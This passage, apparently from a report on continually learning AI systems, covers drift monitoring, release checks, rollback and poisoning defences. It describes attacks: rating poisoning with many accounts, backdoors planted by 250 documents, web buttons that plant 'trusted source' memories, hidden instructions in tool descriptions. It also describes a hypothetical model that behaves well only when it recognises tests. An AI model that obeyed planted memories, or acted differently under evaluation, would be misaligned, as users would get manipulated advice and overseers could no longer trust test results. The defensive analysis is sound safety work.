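Some researchers let the guard, the separate system that can block an agent's actions, learn along with the agent. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the guard's weights frozen and turns users' reports of its mistakes into written rules. On three sets of test cases, this raised the guard's average F1 score, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, from 0.818 to 0.962 out of 1.

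The obvious objection is that a learning guard can drift too. If users report correct refusals as mistakes, the guard will learn to allow things it should block. LiSA's main defence is to ignore a general rule until enough evidence supports it. If s cases have supported a rule and c have contradicted it, counting the reports that first gave rise to it, its confidence is

the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c).

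LiSA uses a general rule only if a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy reaches 0.55. Given the evidence, there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is higher than this estimate. If no cases contradict the rule, the estimate equals 0.05 raised to the power 1/(s + 1), where s is the number of supporting cases. One supporting case gives 0.22, four give just under 0.55 and five give 0.61, so a rule with no contradictions needs at least five supporting cases.

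The same formula would have helped the imaginary refund agent. Its one successful refund scores 0.22, while 30 successful explanations out of 50 score about 0.48, so explanations now rank higher despite their lower raw success rate.

Kim and colleagues tested this defence by making 20% of the reports wrong. The full system still scored 0.917, but without the confidence test it fell to 0.854, losing most of its gain over the fixed guard. The objection therefore applies to careless learning, but LiSA's confidence test prevents much of the problem.

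The errors in that experiment were random, but real errors often aren't. If five employees report the same correct refusal because it annoyed them, their complaints could be enough to establish a bad rule. LiSA also has narrower rules for situations where similar cases have different right answers, and these don't have to pass the confidence test. The simulations lasted only five to ten days, and the guard received feedback on every mistake it made, whereas real users can't report leaks they don't notice.

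*SafeCoEvo* goes further by training the guard's weights. The system also revises a set of written safety rules after every task, while the agent's own model stays frozen. Over 1,024 tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 28.4% with fixed rules and a fixed guard to 18.0% when the rules were revised. Training the guard halfway through lowered the rate to 14.0%, compared with 24.1% for the best rival system that learns.

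To limit drift, the training penalises the guard for moving away from its original verdicts. It minimises

L + β D(new guard, original guard),

where L is low when the guard judges well, D measures how far its verdicts have moved, and β sets how much that movement counts. A large β keeps the guard close to a version that people have tested, but it also preserves that version's blind spots.

The case for training the weights is weaker than the case for learning rules. On 300 new tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 7.67% with or without the first round of guard training. A guard trained on all 1,024 tasks reduced it to 5.67%, only six fewer cases. Training also made the guard slightly more likely to block safe cases. On one outside test, it caught 75.5% of the unsafe cases, up from 72.8%, but correctly passed 88.4% of the safe ones, down from 89.6%. That is a good trade-off if it happens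 once, but the same shift after every update would eventually make the agent useless.

SafeCoEvo also learned from the official verdicts of the tests it was taking. An operator has no such verdicts for live work, and if it uses customers' ratings instead, the guard will learn from the same approvals that misled the refund agent. As a precaution, the operator could keep the original guard running beside the learning one and ask a person to decide when their outputs differ. The number of differences would also show how far the learning guard has moved from the original.

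## Retesting updates and watching for change between tests

A system that keeps learning needs retesting because its earlier safety tests were run on a version that people no longer use. Retesting is easy enough when a new version arrives twice a year, but when one arrives every few hours, small tests miss real changes, large ones cost too much, and frequent ones raise many false alarms.

### Why a test result expires

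The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to explain the problem. Before release, CodeBot passes its tests: it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. Its weights then change as users accept, reject and correct its suggestions, and after six months the test report could be wrong in three ways.

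CodeBot may have become more capable. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns from those discussions how to exploit such vulnerabilities. Even if it refuses requests as often as before, it could now do more harm when it doesn't refuse than the report indicates.

CodeBot may also have become less likely to refuse. Many people who object to a refusal really are security professionals or just annoyed developers. If CodeBot trains on what satisfies users, it learns that giving in usually works and does so more often, even if nobody attacks it.

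Finally, CodeBot may have learned to recognise tests by their formal wording or systematic questions and to behave more carefully during them. Its score then stays high while its behaviour with real users gets worse.

Repeating the original refusal test would show that CodeBot now refuses less often, but detecting its new hacking skills would require a separate test of what it can do. If CodeBot recognises the test, repeating it would be falsely reassuring. These cases are hypothetical. Researchers have measured falling refusals in several learning agents, but nobody has shown a released product learning from its users to spot tests.

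Test results also go out of date when only a system's memory changes. The coding agent whose refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% had the same weights throughout. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends checking safety, privacy and tool use after every change, including the addition of documents to the collection a system searches. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that a new prompt template, memory rule or tool can reopen a leak that an earlier version had closed.

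A company that uses someone else's model may not know that it has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that providers update models without changing the name or address that customers' software uses. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023.

### From baseline to rollback

The operator first needs a baseline, a fixed and fully tested version to compare later ones with. This means saving the weights, memory, tools, instructions and settings together, in a form that still runs. Testers will later want to run new tests on the old version, so keeping only its scores isn't enough.

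The baseline should get a much larger test than any single update, since an error in it affects every later comparison. With 10,000 different harmful prompts and a refusal rate of 99%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also recommends a null test, in which the same version answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan found that an unchanged model could differ from itself by up to about 3 points on different servers, which is enough to hide a serious change or be mistaken for one. Both versions should therefore be tested on the same server.

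Testers also have to cover each setting people will use. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would take more resources or power than a task required. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave the safe answer 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model can pass a test with full reasoning and then fail when reasoning is reduced.

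The next step is to set limits on drift before seeing any results. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives to request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. Suppose testers send 1,000 requests to two versions. The new one answers 20 that the old one refused, and refuses 10 that the old one answered. The refusal rate moves by only one point, but D is 3%, and testers now have 30 requests to read.

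Some of those changes may be chance. Kaplan cites a study in which two older GPT models gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, so a D of 3% could occur without any change to the system. The null test shows how large a D to expect from an unchanged system. D also misses changes in an answer's content, such as an insecure program in place of a secure one, so *RADE* pairs it with a check of correctness.

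A single limit on the overall score could miss a large drop in one trait. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average across seven traits fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while the score for avoiding self-interested choices fell by about 18. Chishti and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of risk. Their example for a coding assistant requires more than 95% of its database code to pass the tests, all structured output to follow the right format, and no security violations. They admit that such thresholds are based on intuition. An operator can at least start from the expected harm. If CodeBot receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, each percentage point drop in its refusal rate means 100 more harmful answers a day.

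A developer can also limit drift during training. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) chooses training examples to keep the predicted change in other behaviour within a set limit, though a tighter limit generally means the model learns less of the new task. Its predictions followed the measured drift very closely in one setting (a rank correlation of 0.97) but only loosely in another (0.67), so the developer still has to test the updated model.

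Each update then goes through a release check, where the software blocks any update that exceeds a limit until someone has looked into the reason. Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on several Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. They found real differences in formatting that an overall score could hide. They also report a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suspect an unannounced change by the provider. Ordinary randomness could explain it just as well, because a model that gets a task right 90% of the time passes five runs in a row only 59% of the time.

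An update that passes should go to a small share of users first. If a service handles a million conversations a day, 1% of them over five hours comes to about 2,080. If none of those shows a serious failure, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 700, and only if someone would have noticed each failure. The limited release is still worthwhile because a major fault would affect 1% of users instead of all of them.

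The operator keeps monitoring the system after everyone has the update. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor* lists continuous performance evaluation, anomaly detection, intervention and incident response as parts of this work. Live figures are hard to interpret alone. For example, refusals may fall because the system has become less careful or because fewer people asked for something harmful that week. Sending the same kinds of test request throughout the day helps to distinguish between these causes.

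The last step is rollback, returning the system to an earlier saved version. The operator should restore weights, memory, tools and instructions together, because notes written by the faulty version can carry the fault into the old one. Staff also need to remove the faulty version's records from the training queue, or the next update may reintroduce the fault. Going back one version works for a sudden fault, but with gradual drift the previous version is nearly as bad, so the safe choice is the last version that passed a full evaluation.

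Rollback isn't always possible, especially if the provider has withdrawn the old model. A customer in that position needs a second, tested model ready to take over. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter on running AI systems that handle personal data, also suggests taking the system offline or filtering the inputs and outputs that cause trouble.

### When to repeat the full evaluation

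A release check is a short test of known risks. A full re-evaluation repeats everything that testers did before the first release, including tests of dangerous skills and attempts by experts to break the safeguards. It should follow when:

- the system exceeds a drift limit and a second check confirms it;
- a capability test shows a marked gain in a dangerous skill, even if refusals haven't changed;
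- the system gets a new tool, a wider permission or a new group of users;
- the developer changes the base model, the reward, the learning method or the source of data;
- a serious incident exposes something the tests missed, or test questions turn up in the training data;
- a fixed period, perhaps three months, has passed since the last one.

The last condition matters because release checks cover only the problems somebody anticipated. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that updated documents and prompt templates can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. Regulated products may need reassessment after these updates too.

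Learning has to stop during a full re-evaluation, and only a version that passes should become the new baseline.

### How many prompts a release check needs

Suppose CodeBot receives new weights every five hours, like Cursor's coding model, and its baseline refuses 99% of harmful requests. The operator wants to detect a fall to 97%, which would triple the share of harmful requests that CodeBot doesn't refuse.

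The check can go wrong in two ways: it can raise an alarm about an unchanged system, or it can miss a real fall. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a fall to 97%. If p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ the lower rate, the usual approximation for the number of prompts is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on a normal curve that leave 5% and 10% in the tail. With 0.99 and 0.97, n is about 365.

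That's a modest test for a single update. But 30 days contain 144 updates, and if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator should expect about seven false alarms (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). Engineers who find nothing wrong seven times a month will soon stop looking carefully. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the month to 5%, the operator can allow each check only a 0.035% chance (0.05/144). The 1.645 in the formula then becomes 3.39, and n rises to about 770.

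Both figures are too low. The formula assumes that the number of failures follows a symmetrical bell curve, which fits badly when failures are rare. Exact binomial probabilities give the following:

| | Prompts by the approximation | Prompts by exact calculation | Failures that raise an alarm | False alarms per check | Chance of catching a fall to 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 365 | 390 | 8 or more | 4.5% | 90% |
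| 144 checks, corrected | 770 | 936 | 22 or more | 0.03% | 90% |

With only 365 prompts, the operator would still have to set the alarm at eight failures and would catch the fall 86% of the time. With 770 prompts, the operator would have to set it at 20 failures and would catch the fall 77% of the time. The corrected test needs about 135,000 prompts a month, and each check needs more than twice the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench.

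The operator can use fewer prompts by running 390 and then, only if eight or more fail, another 390 fresh ones. A false alarm now requires two unlucky results in a row, so the expected number of false alarms decreases to about 0.3 a month, with an average of 407 prompts per check. The chance of catching the fall at the first check drops to 81%, but if the fall persists, the chance of missing it at two updates in a row is under 4%.

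*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that examines a model's answers as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The test controls the false alarm rate and has a tolerance setting so that it can ignore small changes. It detected changes in toxicity and translation using hundreds of prompts.

All these numbers are for independent prompts. Rewording one question six times gives much less information than asking six different questions. In Kaplan's data, such rewording multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so an operator who relied on paraphrases might need 1,170 prompts instead of 390. A better judge would help little because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so extra money should go on more questions.

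### Slow drift and a perfect score

Suppose each update lowers CodeBot's refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points. The operator would need about 350,000 prompts to detect one such drop, even if the previous version's rate were known exactly. Nearly every update will therefore pass a comparison with the previous version. After 40 updates, which take a little over eight days, the refusal rate will have fallen by two percentage points, and no single update will appear responsible.

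The gap from a fixed baseline keeps growing until the check can detect it. With 936 fresh prompts at each update, the check will probably raise an alarm by the twentieth update and almost certainly by the twenty-fifth. If the operator moved the baseline forward after every successful check, the gap would return to 0.05 points each time and the drift could continue undetected indefinitely.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is approximately

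p = 3/n.

If all 936 prompts produce refusals, the true failure rate could still be about 0.32%. At 50,000 harmful requests a day, that rate would result in 160 harmful answers a day. Even under a rule that permits no security violations, a system that passes 25 tests could still have a violation rate of 11%.

### Leaked tests, private conversations and personal versions

A system that learns from use may also learn from its own tests. The Oxford Initiative warns that the system could then learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safe. Operators should test a copy of the system with learning switched off, keep the test records out of the training data, and search that data for test questions that got in another way, such as through a user who had read them online.

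*RADE* recommends testing with both a permanent set of questions and a new one. If an update refuses 99% of the permanent set but 95% of the new one, the new questions may be harder. The operator can check this by running the saved baseline on both sets. If the baseline refuses 99% of each, the update has probably learned the old questions. This comparison needs more prompts because the operator no longer knows the baseline's rate in advance. The approximation gives about 840 for each version, though giving both versions the same questions can reduce that number.

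Fresh questions don't help if the system recognises them as tests. According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. The models showed no more or less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, which is reassuring, but nobody had trained those models to hide anything. Questions taken unpredictably from real use would be harder to recognise as tests.

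Using real conversations and watching live behaviour both intrude on users' privacy. The operator can reduce the intrusion by recording only the type of outcome for most conversations, keeping the full text of a small random sample, and deleting that text after a few weeks. But a record marked "answered" can't show that the answer contained insecure code, and a small random sample can easily miss such code. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns that harmless details may later identify someone when combined with other data, so the operator also needs a firm time limit for keeping monitoring records.

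Personal versions make full retesting impossible. In Chan's case of 720,000 new company versions a day, testing each with 390 prompts would take about 281 million prompts a day. Testing 300 versions at random and finding no bad ones would show only that fewer than about 1% were bad, so nearly 7,200 of that day's versions could still be bad.

It is better to test both the update process and a sample of its results. Engineers can invent users with difficult histories, such as a person who objects to every refusal or a manager who approves everything, and see what model each one produces. They can then limit how much any personal version may change and reserve the larger tests for versions that have changed the most or could do the most damage. This requires a quick way to measure how much a version has changed.

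### Monitoring mechanisms instead of behaviour

The Oxford Initiative proposes looking inside the model. If researchers knew which parts of a network produced refusals, they could check whether those parts had survived an update. Checking 50 known features would be quicker than sampling large numbers of prompts, engineers could do it at every update, and it might reveal damage before behaviour changed. The Initiative acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet.

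*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited version that tracks seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and the tendency to seek power. For each trait, the researchers gave a model opposing instructions and used the difference in its internal activity to define a direction. At every checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts, measured how far the average activity had moved along each direction, and used the seven measurements to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers.

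Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from models with seven to nine billion weights. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, the warning came at or before the point where behaviour crossed the danger threshold. Nearly half of the checkpoints (217) were dangerous, and false alarms would make up a larger share of warnings if dangerous checkpoints were rarer. If only one of CodeBot's 144 monthly updates were dangerous, a 2% error rate on the other 143 would produce about three false alarms for each real one. Nghiem and colleagues propose using the monitor to trigger behavioural tests, and at these error rates it would do that very well. They also warn that it may need recalibration for a different architecture, training method or starting point, or for longer training.

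Kaplan applied the same code to the model trained on harmful medical advice. The readings rose steadily with the share of harmful data, even where reasoning kept the change out of the model's answers, so they detected a change that an ordinary behavioural test had missed. But they also moved when the trait being measured had not worsened. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the further shift caused by harmful content, yet the model's answers became no more self-interested. To interpret the reading, a developer needs a second copy of the model trained on comparable harmless data, and a system learning from live use has no such copy.

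Refusal shows the same difficulty. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the internal direction linked to refusal in three models during ordinary training and found that it moved in all of them, mostly early on, so an alarm triggered by any movement would sound all the time. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found that movement may not indicate harm. They trained two models on three tasks in a row and compared two ways of protecting safety: practising refusals during the new training, and keeping the model's output scores close to those of the original. On Mistral-7B, practising refusals moved the direction further but left the model carrying out far fewer harmful requests, though it also refused many more harmless ones. On Llama-3-8B, refusals after such practice largely persisted when the researchers erased the direction, so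 the model must have been refusing by some other route.

A monitor that watched only that direction would therefore have given the stronger warning for the Mistral model that complied with fewer harmful requests. It could also miss a system that keeps its old refusal mechanism but stores notes that make it refuse less often, unless engineers take the readings with those notes loaded. Internal monitoring is useful for choosing which updates to test first and for finding changes that don't show up in a model's reasoning, but it can't yet replace testing what the system does.

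### What NIST's proof shows

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev supported a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), builds on Kurt Gödel's discovery that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them.

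The theorem in the paper is about something else. It concerns a checker, a program that verifies proofs, and a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
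3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some x. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that x.
4. This search program consists of fixed instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write (20 bits for a million). If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits. But it prints x, which contradicts the statement.

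So the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts. This shows that no checker can verify certain facts about the length of computer programs, but it doesn't show that a prompt can get past a guardrail. By Vassilev's definition, x is a prompt that the policy already blocks, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would print it.

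The theorem can't imply that every filter has a hole. It applies to a filter that refuses everything, since that filter blocks infinitely many prompts, yet no attack on it can succeed. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, where prompts have a maximum length, but it has the same gap and a second one. If short programs can print every blocked prompt, the statement in step 1 is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts this case as a success, although the theorem is supposed to guarantee a true statement that the checker can't verify.

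NIST's conclusion may still be right about useful systems. Vassilev describes many ways to disguise a harmful request, from poetry to pictures made of letters, and cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This is good reason to keep looking for weaknesses. But even on NIST's reading, the proof would not show how common successful attacks are, how hard they are to find, or whether monitoring would catch them. The proof also does not concern learning, since it would apply equally to a model that never changed.

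In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a more careful result, for programs rather than prompts. Suppose an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper has to decide which may run. No set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action while rejecting every one that eventually does. Watching a program run will reveal any violation when it happens, but a thousand steps without one don't prove that the next will be safe.

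Pérez-Acle states that this is a worst case and gives no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were adversarial rather than typical. A gatekeeper can also accept only programs it can verify. This means rejecting some safe ones, which is often a sensible tradeoff.

NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. NIST recommends that expert teams keep searching for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against whatever those teams find, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. But each change to a guardrail is also an update, so it needs its own release check with both harmful and harmless requests.

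## Protecting the learning process from attackers

An attack on a chatbot that has no memory and has stopped learning usually ends with the conversation. Someone may trick it into giving dangerous advice, but the next user gets the same model. If the system learns from the exchange, the attack can change what it does for other people weeks later. Security researchers use the term poisoning for feeding a system material that will change its behaviour once it learns from it.

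In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to pick up its style from the people who talked to it. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because Tay would repeat a sentence on request. Microsoft never published a full account of how much Tay had learned. The company had tested Tay with varied groups of users but hadn't prepared for this kind of coordinated abuse.

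Tay's failure was easy to see, but a poisoned assistant today is more likely to favour one supplier slightly, or to misbehave only in a rare situation that nobody tests.

### User feedback

An attacker needs only a user account and some time to poison the feedback a model learns from. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that people who could only write prompts and rate answers could change a model's behaviour for every user. A few hundred poisoned examples had measurable effects, even when diluted with honest feedback. Behaviour that the ratings had reinforced in contrived conversations also appeared in ordinary ones.

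Other work is more reassuring. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need many false preferences to mislead a model trained on a fixed collection of them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds that choices between answers affect a model indirectly, so an attacker can't easily predict the result. But an attacker who can only flip choices in a fixed collection can't create new comparisons, while users of a live product can, because they write the prompts. The more worrying result is therefore closer to how a system that learns from use works.

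An attack would probably change the system's answers on one subject while leaving its overall scores the same. Operators can look for groups of accounts that rate the same answers very differently from everyone else, and they can limit how much any one user influences what the system learns.

Suppose 1,000 people use a health assistant that learns from ratings. Of the 990 honest users, 900 give two ratings a week and 90 give 40. The other ten are hostile and give 1,000 each. If user i gives nᵢ ratings and the operator counts at most c from anyone, the hostile share is

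Σ min(nᵢ, c) over hostile users ÷ Σ min(nᵢ, c) over all users.

| Weekly cap per user | Honest ratings counted | Hostile ratings counted | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,400 | 10,000 | 65% |
| 10 | 2,700 | 100 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1,980 | 20 | 1% |

Without a cap, 1% of the users supply almost two-thirds of the training signal. A cap of ten ratings per user nearly removes their advantage, but it also discards half the honest ratings, all from the 90 people who use the assistant most and may know its faults best. The operator can reduce this loss by keeping every rating but giving less weight to those from anyone who exceeds the cap. If someone gives 40 ratings, each would count as a quarter of a rating.

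The cap is weaker against patient attackers. Without it, the ten hostile users submit 100 ratings a week and reach 300 in three weeks, which is in the range where *LLM Hypnosis* found effects. With a cap of two ratings per user per week, they still reach 300, but it takes 15 weeks. That gives the operator more time to find them but doesn't stop them, so the operator should also add a longer-term limit.

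Attackers can also concentrate on a narrow subject. Suppose honest users rated answers about a rare medicine only 15 times this week, and the ten hostile users use all 100 of their counted ratings on it. The hostile users then supply 87% of the feedback. Allowing one rating per person on each subject lowers their share to 40%, assuming 15 different people gave the honest ratings. If the operator also waits until 200 different people have rated answers about the medicine, the ten make up only 5%. However, the assistant then learns very slowly about rare diseases, where patients may most need it to improve.

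All of this assumes that each person has only one account. If the attackers open 500 accounts, a cap of ten ratings per account lets through 5,000 hostile ratings against 2,700 honest ones, and the attackers' share is back to 65%. Operators can make accounts harder to obtain by requiring payment, a waiting period or proof of identity, but each requirement shuts out some honest people, and proof of identity also requires operators to hold more personal data.

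### Web pages and documents

To poison training data, an attacker has to publish documents, or alter existing ones, somewhere the developer collects text. A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, with academic partners, found that this does not require controlling a fixed percentage of the data. Researchers used to assume that it did, which would make large models very hard to poison.

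Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case the behaviour was harmless, since the model only produced gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

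Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the text, a figure from earlier research, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues further trained models that were already in use, which is closer to how a released system learns. They taught Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, to carry out harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

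This is a problem for continual learning because each new batch gives the attacker another chance to add to the number of poisoned examples. But further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, so a system that keeps learning may also lose some of what an attacker taught it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training survive realistic safety training. Teaching a model more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish may also take more poisoned examples.

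The damage may not show until someone uses the trigger. The poisoned models otherwise behaved normally, so they would probably pass a release check that used hundreds of ordinary harmful requests. Defenders have one advantage in that the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model.

The developer should label each document with where it came from, when the developer collected it and which checkpoint first learned from it. If a website later turns out to have been hacked, staff can use these labels to find the affected checkpoints and roll the model back. Labels take storage and care, and they're useless if a processing step removes them.

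The developer can also quarantine new material for a few weeks before training on it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, but volunteers reverse a lot of vandalism, so a later copy will contain less of it. Quarantine makes the model's knowledge older. A news assistant can compensate by looking up recent pages without training on them.

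### Stored memories

Poisoning a memory is easier still, because the attacker only has to get an agent that takes notes to read a message. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this for advertising. Their websites had buttons offering an AI summary of the page, and clicking one also sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 real businesses, including some in health and finance. It did not report how many succeeded, and some earlier prompts had stopped working.

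A victim would see only a confident recommendation. Most assistants let people view and delete stored memories, which is a good safeguard for anyone who checks them, but few people will connect a recommended supplier with a button they pressed a month ago.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks on five memory designs with four language models, in a simulated office where the agent handled email and calendar invitations. About 98% of the planted messages entered the agent's memory, and about 60% later changed what it did. A filter trained to detect hidden instructions caught none of them. ChatGPT, when asked to look for such instructions, caught 85% of the messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or plain statements of fact.

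Their own defence asks what a note could do if it were false. In its strictest form, a language model scores each proposed note from 0 to 1 on seven questions. The software rejects the note outright if it scores below 0.6 for being harmless. Otherwise it calculates

F = 0.6C + 0.4N,

where C is the average score for sensitivity and source, and N is the average for four lesser questions, such as whether anyone could verify the note. It rejects anything below 0.4, and a second model then checks whether the note has manipulated the first.

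A note's source counts for less here than one might expect. Suppose a note comes from an unknown sender, with a source score of 0, but mentions nothing sensitive and scores 0.25 on the lesser questions. C is 0.5, so F is 0.4 and the note goes through to the second model. Most of the protection comes from judging whether a note could do harm, which depends on a capable judge. This policy let in 15% of the planted notes on average with the three stronger models, but 77% with the small Llama model. A second screen, applied when the agent retrieves a note, reduced successful attacks to under 12% with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama.

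The agents lost little accuracy on ordinary work. Still, a strict policy will block some true and useful notes, because a genuine message about a client's new address could redirect mail just as a false one could. The operator can quarantine these notes until the user confirms them. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of defences, using 1,227 test cases and ten language models. Some attacks used a single false note. Others split the falsehood among several notes that each looked harmless, or planted a note that mattered only in a particular situation. Except in the last column, the percentages below are the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

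| Defence | Single note | Split notes | Dormant note | All attacks | Correct on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Weighing sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| Blocking improbable text | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| Three methods combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

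The combination, which weighs sources, checks notes before saving them and filters out unusual ones, causes only about six extra failures in 1,000 ordinary tasks. The standard filter for improbable text ruined a third of the agent's ordinary work and stopped almost no attacks, so an operator shouldn't assume that a stricter filter is safer. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found a similar difficulty with health records, where a trust threshold could be strict enough to block every entry or loose enough to miss subtle attacks.

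Even in the best result, roughly one attack in nine still succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 68% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.893¹⁰). A newer model is no protection in itself, since without defenses GPT-5 followed the poisoned notes in 67% of cases and GPT-4o in 55%. Another paper with the same short title, *MemPoison* (2026), reports success rates of up to 95% against agents that select what to remember, even with common filters in place.

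Deleting poisoned notes usually repairs the damage. When Gao and colleagues removed the responsible notes, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. Source labels make this easier because staff can delete everything that came from a bad sender. Honest notes also dilute poisoned ones, and *SMSR* (2026) uses this effect to prove a limit on an attack's success. A new user's memory needs the strictest checks because it has few honest notes to dilute poisoned ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes freely helps an agent with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

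### Public tools and other agents

Agents often download tools that strangers have published. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a tool that looks useful or taking over one that is already popular. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a tool's description can contain hidden instructions, which the agent reads when it decides how to use the tool. Agents are poor at rejecting malicious tools, so the operator has to do it.

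The usual sign of trouble is a tool that opens files or contacts servers its job doesn't require. The operator can keep a list of approved tools, fix the exact version of each, and run them without access to passwords or the rest of the computer. Fixing the version prevents an update from making a safe tool dangerous, but it also delays security patches until someone has reviewed them.

Poisoned data can also come from another agent. If an attacker compromises one agent in a group, or just gives it a poisoned document to summarise, the others may accept its message because it comes from within the group. In tests by Gao and colleagues, notes that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than notes from users. The same false statement appearing in several agents' memories would be a warning sign, and investigators should be able to trace it to its origin using the source labels.

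A message has to keep the trust label of its original source. Suppose one agent reads an anonymous web page, combines it with a manager's report and sends a summary to a second agent. The summary should carry the web page's low level of trust, not the manager's or the first agent's. This rule is safe but laborious, because after enough summaries almost everything has a low label and a person has to verify the facts that matter.

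Published defences have large gaps. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under attack and how quickly the effect appears, which gives 28 combinations. Seven combinations had no published defence, though researchers had already documented attacks in three of them. Chu's search, which ended in April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. A benchmark from July by Gao and colleagues partly fills that gap.

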